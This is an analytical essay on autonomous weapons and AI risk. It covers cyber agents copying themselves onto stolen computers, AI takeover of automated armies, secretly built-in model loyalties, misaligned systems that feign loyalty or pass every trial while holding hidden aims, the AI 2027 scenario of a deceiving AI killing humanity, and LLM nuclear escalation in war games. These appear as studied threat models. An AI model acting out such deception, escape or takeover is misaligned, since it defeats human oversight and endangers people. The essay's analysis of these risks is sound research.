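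However, these results are only about breaking into computers. Dubber and Lazar's conclusion also depends on the AI remaining on them, and none of the results shows that a large model could run for months on stolen computers while defenders who knew about it tried to remove it. As far as is publicly known, OpenAI's agents ran on the company's own machines, where the company could stop them.

A model's size may be the biggest obstacle to its spreading copies of itself. Dubber and Lazar reply that thieves have taken hundreds of gigabytes from large organisations, including AT&T and the health insurer Anthem, without being detected quickly. They also suggest that an agent could put full copies only where there was spare capacity and leave tiny programs everywhere else. These replies are only partly convincing. Copying a large file once is much easier to hide than running it continuously on expensive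 chips, because the chips' owners pay for the electricity and usually want to use them. If few places could run a full copy, defenders would also have fewer places to search. Running one model in pieces across scattered machines would avoid some of these difficulties, but Dubber and Lazar acknowledge that this would be slow and unreliable with current methods. They expect engineers to solve that problem within a few years. It will also matter less if capable models become small enough to run on ordinary computers.

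Others object that autonomous software is too fragile to work without supervision, especially against an enemy who tries to confuse it. Dubber and Lazar answer that a network is easier to interpret than a battlefield, since its traffic is labeled and follows published rules. They point out that the WannaCry and NotPetya worms caused more than $14 billion of damage in 2017 without being able to adapt. The worms show that simple software can spread around the world. But each was only a few hundred kilobytes, which made spreading easy, so they are weak evidence about whether a large AI model could spread the same way.

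Even if Dubber and Lazar are right about everything, the outcome might be well short of a takeover. They define a catastrophe as an event that causes enormous losses, and put the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami at the lower end of the scale. An agent could do that much harm by cutting off a country's electricity and water, but to take over it would also need some way to make people obey.

### Armies that cannot refuse

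Automated weapons might let an attacker take over an army. A cyberattack on a conventional army can disable its equipment, but it doesn't give the attacker a force to command. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that whoever breaks into the controls of an automated force can use it.

A human army is harder for an AI system to take over than an automated one. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) compares a sudden AI takeover with the coup of 11 September 1973, in which the Chilean military overthrew President Salvador Allende and began 17 years of dictatorship. The paper suggests that a misaligned AI agent might one day organise something similar remotely. But the Chilean plotters needed many officers and soldiers to cooperate. An AI system that tried this with a human army would have to deceive, pay or threaten many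 people without any of them reporting it. With an automated army, it might only need access to the command system.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes two ways in which soldiers restrain a government, both of which automation weakens. If a government harms the families and communities its soldiers come from, they may revolt or stand aside while someone else overthrows it. Soldiers can also refuse particular orders.

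*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, gives the most detailed account of what could follow. It is mainly about people who use AI to seize power, and it describes four ways they could do so with military AI.

One route to losing control is a flawed chain of command. A head of state might insist that military robots obey him, and the developers might train them to follow both the law and the head of state without settling which comes first. The robots might then carry out an illegal order. A second route is a hidden loyalty. The head of an AI company could build a loyalty to himself into one generation of models and have it passed on to the next, until the military bought systems that secretly answered to him. Third, a group with much better hacking ability than everyone else could break into the forces that a state had already automated. Fourth, the group could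 use AI to design and build a new force in secret. Only this last route does not require the military to have adopted such systems first.

The plotters would need only part of the army. Forethought notes that past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when plotters could keep other units from intervening.

All this requires AI far beyond what exists today. Forethought assumes systems better than the top human experts at planning, hacking and weapons design, along with robots that can fully replace soldiers. It also thinks that secretly building a loyalty into a prominent model would currently be very difficult. Today's attack drones can kill people but can't arrest a cabinet or guard a ministry, so the danger depends on armies automating much more than their drones.

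### Who ends up in power

Each of Forethought's four routes is a form of misuse, which gets easier as AI becomes more obedient. In an AI takeover, by contrast, either nobody gave the order or whoever gave it can't take it back. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) also distinguishes between AI systems that seize government power and people who use them to do it. In its main example, those people are a company executive and a few trusted researchers with private access to their company's next model. Making AI follow its operators' wishes more reliably would reduce the danger of an AI takeover but would not stop a general from using AI to overthrow the government.

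The two dangers can still combine. According to Forethought, plotters might unknowingly use a misaligned system that only appears loyal. Their coup could succeed until the system took power from them. Plotters are especially vulnerable to this because they have to trust the system with a great deal of force, and they can't ask many people to check it without revealing the plot.

When Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, writes about armed drones, he worries mostly that people will use them to seize power. His January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, as summarised by The Decoder, lists swarms of fully autonomous weapons among four technologies that autocracies could use to oppress their citizens. He wants democracies to use AI for defence except where this would make them more like those autocracies. In March, when Anthropic was in open dispute with the Pentagon over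 autonomous weapons, he added that soldiers can refuse unlawful orders, whereas a single leader could in theory command 10 million drones (Business Today, 2026).

AI 2027, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, has an ending in which an AI takes over. The United States fears losing a race with China and uses a superhuman AI system to industrialise quickly and build large numbers of robots. The system has been deceiving everyone, and once it has enough robots that it no longer needs people, it kills them, mainly with a biological weapon rather than armed robots. Military competition contributes by persuading people to give the AI control of factories and supply chains, which they might not have done in peacetime. The scenario shows how such steps might fit together, but not that they are likely.

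Amodei and Forethought both treat human refusal as an important safeguard, but they may expect too much of soldiers. Many have obeyed unlawful orders, including in Chile, where the dictatorship reportedly killed thousands of people and tortured tens of thousands. A robot trained to refuse to take part in a coup might be harder to recruit than a frightened conscript. Forethought wants military AI to refuse some orders, but notes that today's systems follow instructions and leave legal compliance to their human operators.

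Teaching military AI to refuse illegitimate orders can help protect against coups, but it also gives the AI some authority over its commander. If the AI is misaligned or has bad judgment, that authority could lead to a loss of control. A more limited design would let the AI refuse to attack but never refuse to shut down. A force that has shut down can't seize power, but a plotter who controlled one part of the army could try to shut down the rest, so it would still matter who was allowed to give that command. Forethought recommends that governments buy military AI from several suppliers and prevent any one person from directing enough of it to stage a coup.

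### Claude in Venezuela and Iran

American forces already use general-purpose models in military operations. Public reports don't suggest that any of them commands weapons.

The best-known case before the Iran war was the capture of the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026. The Wall Street Journal reported that the operation used Anthropic's model Claude. Small Wars Journal's *Pentagon Used Anthropic's Claude in Maduro Venezuela Raid* (2026) summarises that report as saying that AI helped with targeting when American forces bombed several sites in Caracas. According to the sources for Axios' *Pentagon's use of Claude during Maduro raid sparks Anthropic feud* (2026), the military used Claude both to prepare the operation and during it, but Axios could not confirm what Claude did. The military had access to Claude through Palantir, a defence software company. According to SAN's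 *Pentagon used Anthropic AI in Maduro raid as contract faces review*, an Anthropic employee reportedly asked someone at Palantir after the raid how the model had been used. If so, people at Anthropic did not know what their model had done, which would make it harder for them to notice if it misbehaved.

The United States and Israel began striking Iran on 28 February. Olson (2026), in *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that US Central Command used Claude to assess intelligence, identify targets and simulate battles. Oninvest's *Anthropic's AI played a key role in U.S. strikes on Iran* cites Washington Post sources who said that the platform containing Claude ranked targets in real time. George Washington University's *Media Tip Sheet* (2026) reports that Claude helped the military strike 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, but notes that the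 Pentagon had not clarified how it used the model.

Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) argues that these reports exaggerate Claude's role. The platform is Palantir's Maven Smart System, the descendant of Project Maven. It proposes targets, matches them with munitions and assesses the damage, and parts of it are older than any large language model. Drawing on Shashank Joshi of The Economist, Defense One describes Claude as an add-on that helps the other parts work together and does not recommend targets. The accounts may conflict less than they seem to, because a model that collects, summarises and sorts other software's output could influence which targets people notice without choosing any. The public evidence isn't good enough to settle the matter.

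On either account, several groups of people stand between the model and the weapon. Intelligence staff build a list of possible targets, specialists match them with munitions, and a lawyer advises the commander. Planners then turn the list into a war plan, and operations staff issue orders to the units that attack. A misaligned model in Claude's position could mislead these people, but it could not launch anything. It could command weapons only if a system passed its output to them with nobody in between.

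Misleading the staff could still do great harm, because they have little time to check. During the campaign a Tomahawk missile hit a girls' school in Minab and killed 175 people. The Pentagon's preliminary investigation found that the building had once belonged to a neighbouring Iranian base. It was fenced off between 2013 and 2016, and the Defense Intelligence Agency apparently missed the change. These reports don't show that Claude caused the mistake, and armies have made mistakes because of old records before. But people who miss an accidental error in a target list would probably also miss a deliberate one.

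The war also showed that an AI system can be hard to withdraw even when it does nothing to resist. Hours before the strikes, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude. Central Command used it anyway because, as Olson explains, it was so deeply embedded in the Pentagon's systems that removing it would take months. The people who relied on it had no replacement ready.

### Wartime haste

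The third argument concerns emergencies like this. Kempkey and colleagues examined whether "non-great-power conflict" increases the danger of losing control of AI. The term covers civil wars, proxy wars and any other war in which great powers do not fight each other, so it includes the American war with Iran. They hypothesize that such wars make people more likely to deploy misaligned systems and give them dangerous powers, and less able to notice and stop those systems when something goes wrong.

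Making an AI system safer can take time, and it may also make the system slower or less capable. A government that is losing a war may think defeat is a greater danger than an AI system that misbehaves, and so deploy a system that it would have kept testing in peacetime. Grey and Segerie (2025) say in *The AI Risk Spectrum* that competition in general creates pressure to deploy before adequate safety testing. Kempkey and colleagues acknowledge that if companies and rival states are already rushing, it isn't clear how much pressure a war adds. There would also be little reason to skip safety work if it turned out to take almost no time and barely affect performance.

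A long war takes officials away from their normal work, and a fragile state that runs short of them may give AI wider powers, using it to replace them in intelligence, coordination and decision-making. A misaligned system in such a job would learn more about its surroundings and might be able to issue commands. Its misbehaviour could also continue for longer if nobody had to approve its actions. Kempkey and colleagues think this argument is strongest for fragile states in prolonged wars. They also consider whether AI might instead help overworked officials keep better records and supervise more. The effect depends largely on whether AI assists officials or replaces them. The American use of Claude in Iran is weak evidence for this pathway, because the Pentagon wanted speed and was not replacing a government that had broken down.

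Military use of AI could make a loss of control more likely and harder to detect or stop. Leaders who believe that an early lead in AI will decide the war may build it into systems that they can't easily change later. Several armies' AI systems may also interact and cause a failure that none of them would have caused alone. Outsiders may not know what is happening in a war zone, or may be unable to tell whether a rogue AI is responsible. Even when the cause is clear, there may be nobody with the authority or safe access to switch the system off. However, satellite images and AI-assisted monitoring now make some war zones easier to observe than they used to be.

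Kempkey and colleagues call this the most speculative of their three hypotheses. The other two are that such wars make great-power war more likely and increase the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism. They give rough probability ratings for parts of the other two but don't quantify loss of control, because they think any numbers would be falsely precise. Every pathway also requires the warring parties to obtain very capable AI, and the paper doesn't forecast when that might happen. The known incidents with AI agents occurred in tests run by AI companies, so they provide no evidence about the effect of war. The paper also doesn't compare small wars with a war between the United States and China, which could create the same pressures among states with better AI.

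### Do armies want predictable weapons?

Kempkey and colleagues also raise the most important objection to their own argument. War might make commanders more cautious about AI, because an unpredictable weapon can lose a battle or kill people on their own side. They might prefer to wait for a reliable system.

Military habits give this some support. Scharre told Rodriguez that armed forces are often conservative about new ways of fighting, and that senior American officers strongly believe humans should stay in the loop. Countries have also rarely used the automatic modes on their air defences in combat. An army has a more direct interest in obedient AI than a software company does, because its own soldiers are near the weapons.

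But Scharre also said that what works on the battlefield ultimately decides how armies change. If one side's machines react faster, the other side may feel it has to follow even if it distrusts the technology. Recent American policy doesn't look especially cautious. According to the Brennan Center's *The Military's Use of AI, Explained* (2026), the Pentagon halved the staff of the office that oversees much of its weapons testing while pursuing an "AI-first" approach. A 2024 White House memorandum set out safeguards for AI in national security but let agencies waive them, for instance if the safeguards created "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The Brennan Center also cites reports that in 2024 Maven's software correctly identified a tank about 60% of the time in good weather and only 30% in snow. The military kept using the system, with people checking its results.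 Commanders will evidently accept an unreliable tool if it saves enough time and they believe someone will catch its mistakes.

A further problem with relying on commanders' preference for predictability is that a system can seem predictable without being aligned. Commanders judge a weapon by how it performs in trials and combat. They may send back a drone that attacks the wrong vehicles, but a capable system with aims of its own might pass every trial because behaving well would be the best way to get deployed. The demand for predictability would then protect an army against ordinary malfunctions but not against the kind of loss of control that most worries AI safety researchers.

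Militaries' preference for predictable weapons probably protects least against loss of control when the weapon is a cyber agent. No test network fully reproduces an enemy's, so an army can't test an agent as realistically as it can test a missile on a range. The agent also has to operate where its owners can't easily monitor it. If it put a few extra copies of itself on foreign computers, its owners might not find out for a long time.

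## Dangers of autonomous weapons when control is not lost

Autonomous weapons could be very dangerous even if they add only slightly to the risk of an AI takeover. A weapon can do great harm while under its owner's control. Nuclear weapons, for example, could kill more people in a day than any other weapon, though none has ever escaped human control by acting on its own. Autonomous weapons might let a few people kill a great many, make governments more willing to attack, or turn a minor clash into a large war before anyone could intervene.

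### Killing many people cheaply

In *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care about autonomous weapons* (2020), Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, estimated what it would cost to kill people with drones like those in the film *Slaughterbots*. Each would be little more than a small aircraft, a bullet and smartphone parts, and he assumed that mass production could bring the price down to $100. If half the drones kill someone, each death takes two drones and costs $200, which Aguirre doubled to $400 to allow for delivery. Killing 100,000 people would then take 200,000 drones and cost $40 million.

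For comparison, Aguirre cites an estimate that a 100-kiloton nuclear explosion over downtown San Francisco would kill about 200,000 people. A nuclear warhead costs tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, on top of billions for development. By these figures, the drones would cost about as much per death as a warhead and far less to develop.

Aguirre concludes that some autonomous weapons are weapons of mass destruction, by which he means weapons that let one person kill many people with very little support. *AI Challenges for Society and Ethics* (2022) also finds a strong case for putting armed, fully autonomous drone swarms in that category. The number of people an attack requires matters more than its price, because someone who wants to kill 100,000 people with rifles has to recruit a small army, and some of the recruits may refuse or talk. Aguirre adds that drones could select victims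 by uniform, ethnicity or face and would leave buildings standing, so he thinks people are more likely to use drones than other weapons of mass destruction.

Kyle Bogosian, who served in an artillery unit and has defended autonomous weapons since 2017, disputed much of this in replies beneath Aguirre's post. He first objected that drones costing $100 could fly only about 100 metres, and that those with a range of several kilometres cost several hundred or several thousand dollars. The war in Ukraine supports him on price, since the small attack drones that both armies use typically cost several hundred dollars. Aguirre also suggested that the whole arsenal might fit in one 40-foot shipping container. With 200,000 drones inside, each would have about as much room as a soft-drink can, which leaves little space for a battery.

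He also doubted that as many as half the drones would kill someone. At 20 kilometres an hour, they would need half an hour to reach people 10 kilometres away. The first explosions would warn everyone else, most people would already be in a building or a vehicle, and the drones would soon run out of power. Aguirre replied that this assumes attackers improve little while defenders protect every soft target. Defenders in Ukraine have improved a great deal, and the country's former commander-in-chief called jamming and other defences against drones critical to the war effort. But soldiers who expect drones every day are much harder to kill than people in a city at peace, so hit rates at the front may understate those of a surprise attack.

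Delivering drones to their targets looks easier than it did in 2020. In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine hid drones in trucks and drove them close to Russian airfields. However, a state intelligence service carried out the operation, and it used little more than a hundred drones.

If a drone instead costs $500 and only one in ten kills someone, each death costs $10,000 with the same allowance for delivery. Killing 100,000 people would then take a million drones and $1 billion, 25 times Aguirre's total. Many governments could still afford that. A terrorist group could not, and it would also struggle to build, charge and launch a million drones unnoticed. Bogosian thought that no group other than a state could manage even hundreds of thousands. Aguirre agreed that smaller states were the greater danger, but pointed out that states sell weapons and sometimes lose them.

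Bogosian also objected in 2020 that nobody seemed to be developing such drones, but this objection is weaker now. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues, 2024) counts at least 24 models of loitering munition in 16 countries. These drones circle until they find a target and then crash into it. The specifications of more than a dozen models suggest that they can follow or attack individual people without help, though manufacturers are often vague about this and some of the claims may be advertising.

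Drones have killed very large numbers of soldiers in Ukraine, but this took several years and many thousands of pilots, mechanics and suppliers. Nobody has yet shown that a handful of people could do the same. A massacre by a government that already has drone factories is much easier to imagine, and would need few advances in technology.

### Would governments attack more readily?

Simmons-Edler and colleagues are more concerned about ordinary wars. They assume, generously, that autonomous weapons will kill no more civilians than human soldiers do now. They argue that the weapons could still cause more deaths in total, because a leader who sends machines loses fewer soldiers, and so may start wars that would otherwise have been too unpopular with voters.

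A country that attacks a much weaker one with autonomous weapons might lose hardly anyone. The defenders could no longer deter an invasion by threatening heavy casualties on the battlefield, so they might turn to terrorism and assassination instead. Between equally powerful countries, the danger is that governments come to see small clashes as acceptable, and one of them escalates. Better engineering doesn't reduce these dangers, because more capable weapons let a government put fewer soldiers at risk. With fewer people on the battlefield, there would also be fewer witnesses to war crimes.

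Bogosian replies that machines cost money too. He argues that a government has no new reason to go to war if its machines are only as good as its soldiers and it would be equally sorry to lose either. He accepts that governments may care much more about losing soldiers. Assuming that half of those who die in wars are civilians, he calculates that robots would raise total deaths only if governments counted the difference between losing soldiers and losing comparable machines as more than a third of the whole cost of a war. He thinks robots could raise or lower total deaths, with better results in wars of national security than in foreign interventions.

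Interventions are the difficult case because replacing only the attacker's soldiers with machines may save few lives. If half the dead are civilians and machines replace every soldier on both sides, each war kills half as many people, so total deaths rise only if wars become more than twice as common. But if only the attacker has machines, and its soldiers would have made up 5% of the dead, each war kills 5% fewer people. An increase of just over 5% in the number of such wars would cancel that benefit.

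Bogosian's best point is that remote control has the same effect. A pilot who flies a drone from another continent is as safe as one replaced by software, so a ban on autonomous weapons alone would leave much of the temptation. Aguirre concedes this for the United States, where he expects drones with human pilots to provide most of the same advantages. But remote control needs a pilot for each drone or small group of drones, and a radio link that the enemy can jam. Autonomy would let a government fight a much larger war without risking its own people.

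There is little evidence on how strong the effect is. Aguirre points out that the United States has readily used drones to strike targets in countries where it might not have sent troops. Bogosian answers that governments go to war over national interests, and that history doesn't show them becoming much more willing to fight as weapons become more precise. Both can be right, since a government might order more strikes without starting more full-scale wars. The argument of Simmons-Edler and colleagues is convincing for small interventions, but closer to a guess for wars between major powers, where leaders have much more to fear than the loss of soldiers.

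### Weapons that react to each other

Suppose two rival navies keep armed drones near a disputed island, and neither government wants a battle. One drone turns sharply to avoid a collision. Software on one of the other navy's drones classifies the turn as the start of an attack, and that drone fires. The first navy's other drones fire back, both networks send reinforcements, and the battle is over in less than a minute. Every drone follows its instructions, and both governments can still recall their drones, but the drones may all be destroyed before an officer understands what is happening.

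Armies can't easily prevent this with better engineering. As Aguirre explains, a commander wants to know exactly what a weapon will do, but an enemy who can predict the weapon can trick it. Designers are therefore under pressure to make weapons flexible and hard to predict. They also have to make them fast, because the side that observes, decides and acts first usually wins. When two forces built this way meet, nobody can predict the result, and a side that pauses for human approval puts itself at a disadvantage. Aguirre cites Paul Scharre's doctoral dissertation, which concluded that widespread use of fully autonomous weapons would probably undermine stability because of unintended attacks.

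*Autonomous weapon systems and military artificial intelligence (AI) applications report*, Founders Pledge's guide for philanthropists, describes the dangers that exist even when humans keep control as more neglected than the "killer robots" in public debate. One of these dangers is automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much, which could affect officers who still have time to decide.

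Bogosian accepts that machines would make violence break out faster. But he expects armies to hand over decisions about using force only when machines are at least as good as people at avoiding errors, and he thinks a battle between machines would be easier to settle. A government can pay compensation for a wrecked drone, and nobody has to avenge it. In June 2019, for example, Iran shot down an American surveillance drone, and President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying that killing about 150 people would be disproportionate to the loss of an uncrewed aircraft.

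That drone was alone, and Trump had hours to think. In a fight between swarms, the machines might attack a crewed ship before either government could offer compensation. A navy that had lost its drones might also feel vulnerable and decide to strike first with its remaining forces. Bogosian's argument about errors has another weakness, because each side's software could be very accurate in tests and still misinterpret the behavior of enemy software it had not encountered before. Nobody knows how often this would happen, since no two armies have yet fought each other with large autonomous forces.

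### Multiplying by the chance of nuclear war

Much depends on whether such a clash could lead to nuclear war. Aguirre assumes that a large nuclear war would kill between one and seven billion people in its first year, and cites estimates that put the chance of one over the next few decades between about 0.5% and 20%. He then supposes that autonomous weapons raise that chance by a tenth, for example from 10% to 11%. The expected loss, which is the added chance multiplied by the number of deaths, would range from 500,000 lives (0.05% of one billion) to 140 million (2% of seven billion), which Aguirre rounds to 150 million.

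He compares these figures with the number of soldiers machines might save, and concludes that the trade is very bad. In a 2020 reply, Bogosian wrote that about 87,000 people a year were dying in wars involving states. He estimated that if automation cut that by a quarter, it would save about 650,000 lives over three decades. He admitted that a 10% rise in the chance of nuclear war would outweigh this benefit, but thought 10% was too pessimistic.

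The two sets of numbers can be combined to find how large a rise would cancel Bogosian's benefit.

| Assumptions | Chance of nuclear war | Deaths | Expected deaths from a 10% relative rise | Relative rise that cancels 650,000 lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.5% | 1 billion | 500,000 | 13% |
| Middle | 10% | 4 billion | 40 million | 0.16% |
| High | 20% | 7 billion | 140 million | 0.05% |

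Under the low assumptions, Bogosian's argument holds by a small margin even if Aguirre is right about the 10%. Under the middle assumptions, an increase in the chance of nuclear war from 10% to 10.016%, which would be too small to detect, is enough to reverse that result.

The result depends on the assumed 10% rise in the chance of nuclear war, which Aguirre chose as an illustration and didn't derive from data. Nobody has measured whether autonomous weapons raise that chance at all. They might lower it if battles between machines turned out to be easier to settle, and on the middle assumptions a fall of 0.16% would save another 650,000 lives. The calculation still shows that any noticeable effect on nuclear war would probably matter much more than the soldiers saved in smaller wars, but not whether that effect would be good or bad.

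### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers can't create a nuclear crisis to see how AI would affect it, so several teams have put language models in charge of imaginary countries. These experiments test the kind of model that might advise a government, not the software that guides a drone.

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes simulations in which eight copies of a language model each ran a country for 14 days. Each day the copies chose from 27 actions, ranging from peace talks to a full nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models in three starting situations (a quiet world, an invasion and a cyberattack), with ten runs of each. All five models escalated at first, and none de-escalated to a statistically significant degree over the two weeks. A version of GPT-4 without the usual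 training to follow instructions and avoid harm chose nuclear actions about 7% of the time, once with the explanation "We have it! Let's use it." Nuclear actions made up 0.1% to 0.2% of the total for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, while the standard GPT-4 and Claude 2 never took any.

Those models are long out of date, and the results were sensitive to the setup. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) repeated the quiet scenario with one small model, Mistral-7B. Reducing the randomness of its answers almost to zero cut the average escalation score by 48%. Adding fewer than 50 words that told the model to think about de-escalation before acting cut the score by 57% and ended nuclear use. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Their experiment does show that users have some influence over escalation,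 but an adviser who wanted a war could presumably use a few words to make the model escalate more.

*AI Arms and Influence* (2026), by Kenneth Payne of King's College London, describes a more elaborate study with newer models. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the Cold War superpowers, in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 or so options ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Nuclear-level actions also had a 5–15% chance of accidentally becoming more extreme than the model had chosen, and the opponent couldn't tell that this was an accident.

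At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are smaller and intended for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. Threats of a strategic attack, meaning a full-scale attack on the enemy's homeland, occurred in 76%. All-out nuclear war was rarer. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because an accident made its chosen action more extreme, and Gemini reached it once by deliberate choice. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing. Opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of nuclear threats and attacks.

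GPT-5.2's behaviour changed most with the situation. In games without a deadline, it rarely used nuclear weapons and lost every match against the other models. In games with a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons every time and won 75%. A safety test without deadlines would have made it look much more restrained than it was. However, the games with deadlines also had different stories and stakes, so the deadline may not explain the whole change.

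The game's rules are partly responsible for the alarming 95% figure. On each turn, the side that has escalated further gains territory in proportion to the gap, and a side that gains enough territory wins outright. A model that concedes while its opponent escalates loses territory. The rules reduce both armies' strength, but civilian deaths don't count against the winner. A human player who wanted only to win might also use nuclear weapons, but Payne had no human players for comparison. He cites an earlier study in which Lamparth and colleagues found language models significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China, but those models were older than the ones he tested.

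It is also unclear whether models treat a game like a real request for advice. When *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) asked nine models directly about launching a nuclear strike, several refused to answer. All nine took part when it presented the same decision as a move in an academic game. This could mean that simulations exaggerate the danger. It could also mean that a staff officer who calls a question an exercise will get an answer the model would otherwise withhold.

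Wording also affects the newest models. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) tested eight of them, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, in a dispute over Greenland. All eight escalated more after a prompt that emphasised coercion, while one that emphasised law and self-determination strongly reduced escalation. When models are this sensitive, researchers could get almost any headline result by trying many phrasings. For *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), experts tried to avoid this by choosing the ideas to test from the literature on nuclear strategy before they wrote the prompts.

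We can't estimate from these experiments how likely AI is to start a nuclear war. But they are a reason for governments not to rely on one model's advice in a crisis, because a change in wording that an exhausted official might not notice can change the recommendation.

### AI in nuclear command

No government is known to have let AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons, and Payne says that nobody proposes to give language models that decision. American policy requires a human in the loop for decisions to use nuclear weapons, and the United States and China agreed in 2024 that humans should stay in control of such decisions. In 2023, members of Congress introduced a bill to legally require human oversight of American launch decisions. But nuclear command is among a state's most secret activities, so outsiders can't check how these countries apply their policies.

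AI is more likely to be used at earlier stages, to interpret warning data, assess an enemy's intentions or draft options. Payne expects AI to play a larger part in assessing escalation and in communication during crises. A human would still make the final decision, but possibly within minutes and based on conclusions that nobody had time to check. Rivera and colleagues warn that people may come to carry out a model's proposals with minimal thought. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that it was a false alarm. He had reasons to distrust the system, which was new. An officer with a better system that had been right for years might have believed the warning.

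A government could also have a reason to reduce human control. Payne describes survey experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz which suggest that a nuclear threat may be more believable when it is backed by an automated system, because fear won't stop a machine from acting. A state that fears a surprise attack might want that advantage. It would then depend on the system never mistaking something else for an attack, and even a perfectly obedient system could make that mistake.

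### Could machines fight more humanely?

Defenders of autonomous weapons argue that these weapons could make war less cruel. A frightened soldier may shoot at someone he can't identify, because waiting could get him killed. A machine can wait, since losing it costs only money, and it won't shoot out of revenge for a dead friend. Aguirre, who opposes these weapons, accepts that they could become much better than other weapons of mass destruction at telling targets apart, and that a responsible army could program them never to attack children or the wounded.

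Bogosian adds that critics idealise the soldiers whom machines would replace. In his experience, soldiers don't think about the ethics of each shot. They memorise rules of engagement, and infantry often fire at a position to keep the enemy's heads down without aiming at anyone. An artillery strike passes from an observer to a fire direction centre to a gun crew, and each person checks only his own part. When such a system kills innocent people, the blame often falls on a commander who set bad procedures, and Bogosian thinks it could fall on an engineer in the same way. He disclosed that he was starting work on a research proposal for the US Army, but said he already held these opinions.

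This is a good reply to the claim that killing by machine is always worse, but it doesn't show that machines would kill fewer civilians, and there is little evidence that they would. A fair test would compare autonomous weapons with soldiers on the same missions, and armies have published no such comparison. In 2024, Maven's software reportedly often failed to identify tanks, which are much easier to recognise than fighters without uniforms. Aguirre thinks that building a weapon that kills effectively may be far easier than building one that obeys the laws of war, which might require something close to human-level general intelligence. If so, armies will have weapons that kill effectively long before they have ones that can follow those laws.

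More accurate weapons would save civilians only if the people giving the orders wanted to spare them. A machine would carry out a massacre for a commander who hates the victims, even though it feels no hatred itself, and it would be less likely than a soldier to refuse.

A lack of fear can also be dangerous. Payne suggests that language models may use nuclear weapons so readily in his games because they don't feel the dread that influenced Kennedy and Khrushchev during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. This is only one of his explanations, and the rules of the game may be a better one. But fear can make a president hesitate to start a war, just as it can make a soldier at a checkpoint shoot too soon. Removing it could save lives at the checkpoint but cause far more deaths if it made leaders more willing to go to war.

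## Kinds of restraint and what they cost in combat

Restraint on autonomous weapons can take several forms, and people often object to a mild one by pointing to the military disadvantages of a drastic one. A government can decline to develop the weapons, or develop them without fielding them. It can also field them but require a person to approve each attack, or refuse to field them until somebody proves they are reliable. A company that sells AI to the military can limit what the military does with it.

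### Five ways to hold back

A country that never develops a weapon mainly gives up knowledge. Its engineers don't learn how to build the weapon, and they learn less about how to defeat an enemy's version. The country may not feel the effects for years, then feel them all at once when a war starts and it has no training data, test ranges or experienced staff. This restraint is also hard to define for drones, because software that finds vehicles in a video has many civilian uses.

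Not fielding a weapon preserves the knowledge but gives up numbers and practice. Soldiers can't learn to fight with a prototype in a laboratory, and an army that changes its mind needs time to catch up. The planned Autonomous Warfare Command gives some idea of how much time. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the project's leaders want to give the services directions on robotics careers by 4 December, consult Congress about new purchasing powers by the end of the year, and nominate a commander by 7 January, but don't expect the command to be ready for its first operations until October 2027. They therefore expect to spend about a year on the organisation alone, even though the United States already makes drones and its defence secretary wants to move quickly.

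If a person must approve each attack, the army still has the weapon, but the weapon acts more slowly and can't be used where there is no radio link. This restraint is the easiest to drop in an emergency if the designers built the weapon to work without approval, because a commander might only need to change a setting. That also makes the restraint less reassuring to everyone else.

Requiring proof of reliability means the army gets the same weapon later. It may also get each software update later, which matters when the enemy keeps changing its jamming and camouflage. In return, fewer weapons fail in combat, so this restraint can leave an army stronger than it would otherwise have been.

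When a supplier restricts how its product can be used, the government can still buy a similar product elsewhere or build its own, so it may lose little capability. But it loses some freedom to decide how to use the product, and the company risks losing the government as a customer.

### What American rules require

American policy relies mainly on proof of reliability. Directive 3000.09 does not ban any type of autonomous weapon. It sets a flexible standard of human judgment and requires developers to test the weapon under realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must also complete its attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it cannot, it must break off the attack or request operator input before continuing.

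Senior officials must review an autonomous weapon before formal development begins and again before the military fields it. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, and so are supervised defences of bases and vehicles. The deputy secretary of defence can waive the review for urgent military need.

Congress has not added a ban. The defence authorization act for fiscal 2026 requires the Pentagon to notify Congress when it waives the directive's requirements. This makes it harder to use the waiver quietly, but it does not give Congress a veto.

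The directive has changed less than the policy around it. The 2023 version was still in force in July 2026, when Just Security urged the Pentagon to update its definitions, and Vincent lists no revision of the directive among the new command's milestones. But in April 2026, without announcing it, the Pentagon revised its doctrine for choosing targets. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries a Bloomberg report, the new text describes humans as initiating actions now and foresees a move to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that faster wars and rivals' progress may require completely autonomous systems.

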